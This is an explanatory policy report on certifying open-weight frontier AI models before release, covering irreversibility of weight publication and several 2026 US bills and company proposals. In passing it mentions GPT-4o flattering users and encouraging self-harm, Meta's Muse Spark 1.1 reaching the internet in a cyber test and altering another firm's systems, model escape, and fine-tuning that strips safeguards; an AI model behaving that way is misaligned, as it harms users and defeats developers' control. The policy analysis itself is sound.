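# Government certification of open-weight frontier AI models: what would be tested, how, and whether it is compatible with openness

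## What it would mean to certify an open model

Government certification of open-weight frontier AI models is a proposed form of regulation in which a national body would test a powerful model before its developer publishes it for download, and would formally confirm that it met stated requirements. Interest has grown because downloadable models now trail the most capable ones by only months, and the most capable ones have acquired skills, such as computer hacking, that governments treat as a security matter. "Open-yet-aligned" is a convenient name for the goal, a model that is safe even though anyone can download it. The term is not an established legal category, and it covers several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

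### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A finished AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. Training is the expensive part, and once it is done, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's help.

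Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to the model over the internet. A frontier model, open or closed, is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. In software, the term means that the code is public and others may modify and redistribute it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. An outside examiner who has only the weights can run and probe the model, but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. The missing parts matter much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model.

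People usually repurpose an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Such refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse, or by removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards sit outside the weights, such as a filter that screens requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable these outside safeguards. A certifier of a closed model could therefore count the whole system,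 including its filters, but a certifier of an open model can count only the safeguards in the weights, and only for as long as nobody changes those weights.

### Why releasing weights is a special case

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the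 same defect, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have gone on working.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut off accounts. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this and may never learn about misuse. Tse and colleagues concede that hosts of closed models have only a narrow view of how customers use the output, but this is still enough to catch some abuse.

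People can also modify open models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. The difficulty of modification depends on the model. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, whereas Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models require so much computing power and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. These views conflict less than they seem to, because one capable group can do the fine-tuning and share the result. Others can then skip that step, though they still bear the cost of running a very large model.

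A certifier of open weights would be approving one version of a model at one point in time, with no practical way to withdraw the copies from use if a serious fault appeared later. Aviation authorities keep that power after they approve an aircraft design, which is why a type certificate still means something years after it is issued. A major change to the design needs a new approval, and the authority can ground every aircraft of that type if a serious fault appears.

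Openness can still be worthwhile, because direct access to weights lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings and lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also helps certification, since any competent laboratory can repeat the certifier's tests on a public model and correct any errors, though only after the release.

### Testing, auditing, certifying and licensing

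Public debate tends to run these four activities together. They come apart once one asks who decides, and what follows from failure.

| Activity | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The tester reports results; the developer decides whether to release | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to act |
| Auditing | An auditor judges whether the developer kept to a rule or to its own policy | An adverse report, on which a board, a customer or a regulator may act |
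| Certifying | An authorised body judges whether a specified model version met stated requirements | No certificate; release stays lawful unless a law makes the certificate a condition |
| Licensing | A public authority grants or refuses permission | Release is unlawful |

Most of what governments do today is testing. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British body since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'" and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. The institute's later essay, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, explained that the field was too young for outside evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Both statements date from the institute's early period, and its methods have since developed, but they come from people who had run the tests.

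On 3 December 2026 the White House met companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. Such an auditor follows a company over time but does not certify a particular model before release.

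AI certificates already exist, but for companies, not models. CEPA, a policy institute, describes the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems. Private bodies inspect the company and award the certificate. Because they examine how the company manages its work, a certified company could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

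The clearest current example of licensing, or something close to it, is a bill called the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of the models it covers would have to give the US National Security Agency access before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. A model could therefore be released lawfully without anyone having found it safe, which is a good reason to distinguish permission from certification.

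Two related terms, "registration" and "licence", cause confusion. Registration is less demanding than any of the four. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report facts about a model to a government database before deployment, and they deliberately leave out licensing and mandatory standards. "Licence" can also mean the terms that a developer attaches to a download. Those terms are hard to enforce. Meta's forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes.

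A certifier also needs requirements to certify against, and hardly any exist for open models. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. Tse and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still knew of no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that such thresholds should be stricter than those for closed models, because access controls can reduce some of the risk of a hosted service but not of an open release. On that view, the same test result could be good enough for offering a model as a service but not for publishing its weights.

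### Three claims inside "aligned"

An authority that certified an open model as aligned might be vouching for any of three things:

- The behaviour claim: the model, as released, behaves as its developer intends.
- The capability claim: the model lacks dangerous abilities, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
- The durability claim: the model stays safe after other people have modified it.

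If a model knows how to plan an attack on a power grid but reliably refuses to help with one, the behaviour claim is true of it but the capability claim is false. Whether the durability claim is true depends on how well the refusals withstand fine-tuning. The capability claim is true of a small model with no dangerous knowledge, but the behaviour claim might still be false because the model flatters and misleads its users. GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025 was a behaviour failure of this kind. The durability claim can also be false when the capability claim is true, because fine-tuning can add dangerous knowledge as well as remove refusals.

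Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. The behaviour claim is about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers can only sample this, under conditions that may not resemble ordinary use. The capability claim calls for worst-case evaluation, in which testers try to remove the safeguards and bring out everything the model can do. Even then, failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

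Tests of durability involve tampering, meaning deliberate changes to a model's weights or inner workings that remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a certifier could at most vouch that a model resists an attacker with a stated amount of data and computing power.

An authority could honestly certify the behaviour of a model that fails on the other two counts. Much of the public would probably assume the certificate covers all three.

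### Who might certify, and whether anyone does

Five public bodies are the most likely candidates to certify open models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the US Commerce Department, evaluates new AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the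 AI Act, the EU's main AI law. China's TC260, a national standards committee, has recommended that developers and open-source communities tighten their rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses.

As of early December 2026, no government issues a certificate that a frontier open-weight model is safe to publish. The American order set up a voluntary review, and under one of its clauses it cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework for that review in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

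Britain is no further along. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, says British policy lacks statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models nor China's 2023 rules on generative AI services provide for a certificate of this kind. The EU code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and the Chinese rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

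The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the US administration's actions since April 2026 amount to a de facto licensing regime. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the main ones: the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. But these actions concerned closed models, and the government blocked or allowed them without formally finding whether they met stated requirements.

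### Four positions

Supporters of government certification want a public authority to review powerful models before release, with the power to hold them back. Their most concrete proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026.

A second camp would give the work to independent verification organisations, private assessors that government licenses to check developers or models. Fathom, which promotes this design, describes a market in which government sets the outcomes and the assessors supply the technical standards. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have such organisations audit developers under the Commerce Department's oversight (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026).

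Advocates of staged release, including Özcan and colleagues, would widen access step by step as evidence of safety builds up, for example from vetted testers to a monitored service and only then to public weights. Staged release is compatible with either kind of certifier. The fourth position is to leave open models out of pre-release review altogether, which is incompatible with both. The White House reportedly adopted this position in August.

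## The case for a government test that can stop a release

Supporters of a government test that can stop a release argue that wrongly releasing a dangerous open model is worse than wrongly holding back a safe one. Holding back a safe model delays its publication by some weeks, but once a dangerous model is out, nobody can recall the copies. A test result can therefore change the outcome only before publication, so supporters want a public authority to decide then whether the model can be released.

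A rough calculation shows why this matters more for weights. Suppose another month of testing would set the developer and its would-be users back by an amount D, and has a probability p of uncovering a serious defect. With a hosted model, finding the defect early prevents only h, the harm people would do between the release and the day the developer noticed and withdrew the model. With published weights, it prevents H, the harm over the whole working life of the copies. The extra month is justified if p × h is greater than D for the hosted model, or if p × H is greater than D for the open one. H is larger than h, perhaps many times larger, so the same doubt about a model can justify delaying the publication of its weights even when it doesn't justify delaying a hosted release. The calculation doesn't settle how long to wait. The probability may be tiny, and H should exclude any harm people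 could do anyway with models already in circulation. The two sides differ widely on how much harm that is.

The usual alternative to a test that can stop a release is to let the company release its product and make it pay for any damage through lawsuits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI policy paper of the same name, accepts that liability and disclosure are workable for most purposes. But Khan thinks they are weak in the worst cases, because damages awarded after a biological attack do not undo it. Lawsuits are even less useful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off a model after publishing its weights, as it could if it hosted the model itself.

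One reason for a government to do the review is that developers otherwise judge their own work. Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, writes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "self-assessment is not enough". Khan notes that where the law requires only transparency, the same company writes the safety policy, reports on how well it followed the policy, and decides what to redact. The other reason is that judging whether a model would really help someone build a weapon may require classified information. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

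### Why open weights should not escape the test

The argument about recall applies especially to open models, yet the White House reportedly left them out of its voluntary review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that a developer's duty to reduce risk should not depend on a "separate business decision" to publish. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test through an outside tester's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that if the incident was a reason to test version 1.1 rigorously, the plan to publish version 1.2 is hardly a reason to test it less.

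Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, since anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true, but a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the data and close the account, while nobody supervises fine-tuning on a private machine. A better answer is that the ease of removing safeguards makes the model's underlying abilities more important, and reviewers could measure those by testing the model with its safeguards removed. Whether testers can do that well is a hard technical question.

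The other common reply, that a ban on weights cannot work because copies spread around the world in minutes, applies only to models that are already public. A required test would stop an American developer who obeys the law from releasing a failed model before any copies exist. Even for public models, MacCarthy points out that most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on clouds owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. A ban would leave a failed model available only on obscure sites that ordinary companies would not use. This would greatly reduce casual use but do little to stop a determined group. If a foreign developer publishes from abroad, an American ban could reach only the platforms and clouds. MacCarthy concedes this and looks to cooperation with China, with access to the US market as the bargaining chip.

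### The argument from improvisation

Sexton (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, but starts from the claim that the US government already stops models and does it badly. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. It acted because another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported it, in calls and meetings, to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government issued no such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed.

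Sexton wants Congress to replace this with mandatory vetting, under which a model that fails does not go on sale. The vetting body could be CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, or licensed private assessors. Before each launch, it would have to consult the intelligence agencies and decide whether the model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

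The memo doesn't discuss open weights, and two of its requirements fit them poorly. Sexton wants oversight to continue after release and decisions to be as reversible as possible, but a government can't reverse a decision to allow the release of weights, only a refusal. The Fable directive shows the limit of improvising. It worked because Anthropic was running the model on servers it controlled, and the same order could not have suspended the model if the weights had been published a few days earlier. Sexton also compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the memo says the United States vets before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the regulator relies heavily on recalls. Medicines are the closer parallel, although a regulator can also pull a drug from pharmacies.

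### Four American proposals

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to a government test that can stop a release. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). A developer would give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once, to at most 60 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

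If the NSA has concerns about a model, it makes recommendations rather than failing the model outright, and the developer generally has to carry them out before deployment. For a hosted model, the agency might recommend a stricter filter or checks on who the customers are. Neither would help once the weights are public, so for an open release it could recommend little except retraining the model or keeping the weights private. Although the bill's wording is the same for open and closed developers, a duty to follow recommendations could therefore act as a veto on open releases but only a condition on closed ones.

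In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a more direct power. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as of September. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how far the power should go or who should run the tests, and they had not published a text.

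Anthropic's draft AI bill would leave the decision to block a model to a court. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, defined as losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, would periodically review each company and its models and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal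 judge in Washington to suspend the model, which no other agency or official could do.

Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three weeks in June, so it has an obvious interest in making the government go to court before acting against it. It also offers a principled defence of the design in its framework, under the heading of overreach. An agency that can act only on listed violations, and only through a court, has less room to punish a company it dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill built around private assessors.

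For published weights, though, the draft has a serious timing flaw. Evaluations are periodic, so a developer could publish between two of them. The word "imminent" adds to the problem because harm from an open model may come months later, after people have fine-tuned it and built tools around it. On publication day, the last day an order would do any good, the government might well be unable to show that any harm was imminent. Under the Senate draft, a company that wanted to publish would have to sue, and the weights would presumably stay private during the case, whereas under Anthropic's the government would have to sue, and the developer could publish until the government won.

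OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, once CAISI has enough expertise, the most capable models must go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments", and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI did not finish in time for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty. Khan argues that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission isn't a gate, and that the scheme amounts to a well-funded government testing team plus a disclosure rule. Khan also acknowledges the value of the scheme's aim, which is to avoid making one government office the censor of what companies may release.

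*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in September, when its requests to Congress included mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. "Gate" suggests that a model could fail and stay unreleased, which would be a real change from June, but the company would need to say who decides.

### Do the proposals reach published weights?

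None of the four proposals has a separate rule for open weights in its published or reported terms. Whether publishing weights counts as deployment therefore depends on the meaning of ordinary words such as "release", and which developers are covered depends on how each proposal defines its scope.

| Proposal | What brings the duty or power into play | Which models or developers it covers | Open-weight developers it would probably catch |
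|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after substantial modification | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Depends on the rules |
| Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill | Regular outside evaluation; a public report when a more capable model goes on general access | Developers above a computing threshold and one of two money thresholds | The largest companies, such as Meta |
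| Senate draft | A government judgement that a model is unsafe | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Few, while open models trail closed ones |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Public release | The most capable frontier models | Few, for the same reason |

Posting weights for anyone to download is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, so the first and last proposals very likely cover it. Anthropic's terms are less clear. Its framework uses the phrase "deploying a covered model for general access", which fits a download, but its list of definitions does not include deployment. Other parts are written as if weights were secret. For example, reportable incidents include the malicious, unauthorised modification of a model's weights, which happens routinely to popular open models without the developer seeing it. Khan finds the same gap in OpenAI's plan, where the duty to report incidents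 exempts open models in practice because their developers cannot observe any.

Only Anthropic gives precise thresholds. Its framework covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft bill as putting that framework into legal form. Meta would almost certainly be covered. A start-up might not be, because a training run of that size costs far less than $1 billion, so a young company could complete one and publish the model while staying under both money limits. Exempting small firms makes sense for paperwork duties but less sense for irreversible releases, since a downloaded model is as dangerous from a small company as from a large one. Anthropic expects that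 dangerous models will take less computing power to train over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be better.

The Senate draft and OpenAI's blueprint consider a model's capability relative to other models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the Senate bill would cover. If the law covers only the most capable models of the day, an open model some months behind can reach the level that triggered a review of a closed one last spring and never face a review itself, because newer models are more capable. A fixed threshold, set at the ability to do a particular kind of damage, would require a review of the open model too.

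OpenAI wants CAISI to assess the "deployed system", including its safeguards, and elsewhere prefers this to assessing the underlying model in isolation. That suits a hosted service, but if a review of an open model counted the developer's own filters, it could pass a model that downloaders would run without them.

A different problem with Gottheimer's bill is that the Commerce Department would have to choose who must submit substantial modifications for review. If only the original developer has to, anyone else can fine-tune an approved open model and republish it with no review. Covering everyone who publishes a modified version would include hobbyists and university groups, and no agency could keep up. Chinese models are another gap, which Gottheimer partly addresses in a companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and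 stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies could still use them.

### Release by default

Both the American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint allow release when the government is late. This compromise is tolerable for a hosted model because the government can still influence it after launch, but an open release ends most of that influence. Suppose the 60 days run out, the developer launches a hosted model, and on day 75 the reviewers discover that it can plan a serious attack on a water system. They tell the developer, which adds a restriction or withdraws the model, and the public has been exposed for 15 days. If the developer had published the weights instead, the discovery would be useful mainly as a warning to water companies.

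The rule would also constrain developers least when many powerful models arrived together, which is when it matters most. Khan notes that CAISI would then be overloaded and miss deadlines. A developer could lawfully gain from this by answering questions slowly or submitting several models at once, unless the review period began only when the reviewers had everything they needed.

There is a decent argument for automatic permission when a review is late. Without it, an agency could block a model by doing nothing, and the developer would have no finding to challenge in court. Khan suggests responding to a missed deadline with a time-limited extension instead. Gottheimer's bill has one such extension, but the same default applies when it ends. A law could instead let the developer offer the model as a hosted service when a review is late, but not yet release the weights. It could also borrow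 from Anthropic's framework, which describes possible emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. An agency that wanted to hold weights past the deadline would then have to give a judge its reasons. This would delay the developer somewhat, but it would preserve the chance to decide on releasing the weights, which cannot be undone.

### The objection from delay

Developers worry that any test that can stop a release will be slow, and other agencies' records give them reason to. Sexton, who favours vetting, concedes that frontier models appear every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. When he announced the bill, Gottheimer responded that it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the 60-day limit on the review partly supports him. But if the NSA recommended retraining a model without some hazardous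 material, that work could take months and would not be subject to the limit.

A two-month delay would also hurt some developers more than others. An open model's selling point is often that it nearly matches the leading models at a much lower price, and that advantage may be brief. Khan compares pre-release evaluation to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. The burden depends on where the threshold for testing is set and who pays. Large companies can run a government review alongside their own final checks, while a small company may have only one model and investors waiting for its release.

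Still, the objection to delay is weaker for open weights than for hosted services in one respect. Companies update hosted models constantly, so OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Open weights come out as distinct, numbered versions, perhaps a few times a year, so a fixed review period suits them better. Developers can also face delays without a statute. Anthropic's suspension in June lasted nearly three weeks, with no timetable, no published test and no way for the company to know what would end it. A firm deadline would at least let a developer plan. On balance, a wait of 30 to 60 days seems reasonable for models that might cause mass harm but unreasonable for the many open models that could not, so most of the objection to delay is an objection to setting the threshold too low.

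### Where the bills stand

Congress has yet to pass a federal law on AI safety, and none of these proposals is close to passing. The American AI Security Act was referred to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in early October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a framework for catastrophic risks that competes with the Senate negotiators' effort.

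The FRONTIER Act had the clearest timetable. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's Republican co-author, Representative Jay Obernolte, told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the AI bills might go to a combined floor vote in December. By the end of November, his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

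Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress sits in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen House members, and a business group, Leadership Now Project, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A law letting the government stop a release would therefore need some Republican votes and, unless Congress could override a veto, the signature of a president whose own executive order disclaims mandatory licensing.

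## The case for licensed private certifiers

A proposal with sponsors in both parties would have licensed private assessors do the testing instead of the government. The law would either give a legal benefit to developers who use them or penalize those who don't.

Supporters expect private certifiers to adapt faster than a statute can. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers licensing assessors to writing detailed technical standards into law, because models and good practice keep changing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agencies adopt new technology late and that Congress underfunds them even when both parties support their work. Ball's example is the bureau that uses outdated computer systems to enforce American export controls on AI chips. The argument that government can't hire skilled staff is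 weaker, since Ball concedes that the British and American testing institutes have recruited able people.

Ball also asks why regulation should be a monopoly. Competing certifiers can try different methods, and a developer can leave one that is slow or expensive. A single regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, media companies and other groups whose incomes AI threatens. Licensing also eases the worry about political censorship, because it puts officials one step further from decisions about publishing weights. But an official who can revoke a certifier's licence can still put pressure on it, so Ball would limit officials to judging certifiers' technical competence and deny them broad power to make rules.

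### A certificate in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In Ball's scheme, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside appointees, which licenses private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers choose whether to apply for a certificate, and the body audits certified developers every year. The certificate covers the whole company rather than one model, because companies update their models almost weekly.

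In return, the developer is protected from tort liability when other people misuse its models. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of telephone fraud, and worries that juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards. The protection doesn't cover a model that escapes the developer's own test environment, or claims under civil rights and consumer laws. Ball would also accept a weaker version in which full protection ends above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage.

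A developer loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdraws the certificate because the developer broke the standards. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that relied on that certifier also loses its protection.

Open-weight models fit this scheme awkwardly. A downloader can learn little about a particular file from a certificate issued to a company. Ball's reason for certifying companies is also weaker here, since a published file stays the same while the company behind it may change or disappear. Ball admits that developers of open models cannot guarantee some of the safeguards a certifier might require, and calls the solution "unclear". Ball suggests that open models might have their own standards, perhaps with a dedicated certifier, but does not specify them.

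Ball also leaves open whether a developer that loses its certificate would become liable for copies people had already downloaded. If so, an open developer could face lawsuits over copies it cannot fix or withdraw. If not, the developer could publish a model, then neglect the standards and still be protected from liability for those copies.

### Compulsory assessors and no protection for developers

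Representatives Obernolte and Trahan kept the licensed assessors but made their audits compulsory for the largest companies. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Assessors licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre would have audited these developers twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours of its release.

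In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing. Only "very large" developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, the bill's name for a licensed assessor. These are companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework.

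To get a licence, an assessor would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the assessor independent of the AI industry. The developer would then have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account how likely and how large each is. For an open model, an assessor would have to estimate the benefits and the risk across all the ways strangers might later use or modify it.

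After each report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, though the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that nothing requires a company to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the 2025 paper came out, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier (Fathom 2026).

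The bill covers published weights by defining deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification. It also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that first hosted a model and later published the weights would therefore have to issue a new public report, including its risk assessments, by the day of publication. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment. But the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for an assessor's approval, so an open release could fall between two six-monthly reports. An emergency order would extend to modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, not someone who had downloaded the model independently.

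The text allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds, so a hostile regulator could not lower them to cover more open models, as some defenders of those models fear. The greater danger is therefore that a capable model from a developer that spends less will never be assessed.

Supporters stress speed most, but that benefit would also take a while to arrive. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, so the first compulsory assessment could easily come 18 months after the bill became law. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would let states keep stricter laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models, but they describe no changes concerning open weights.

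### Certification as a route to more open models

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a 2026 Manhattan Institute memo by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes rewarding developers differently, with a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. AI companies could then cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one). In exchange, each company that used the safe harbour would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

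Companies seem to want this kind of protection. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection in existing statutes as only partial. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Such a waiver would go further than a safe harbour for work against theft, but the companies' interest in it suggests that Congress has something valuable to trade.

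Gupta and colleagues worry that Chinese models have become the default for anyone who wants to run a model independently. In the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. American companies publish weights irregularly and by choice, so other businesses cannot plan around the next release. A government approval requirement can only block models that developers would otherwise have published. Under the Manhattan bargain, a company must release any model that passes its evaluation, including some it would have preferred to keep private, so certification would increase the supply of open models.

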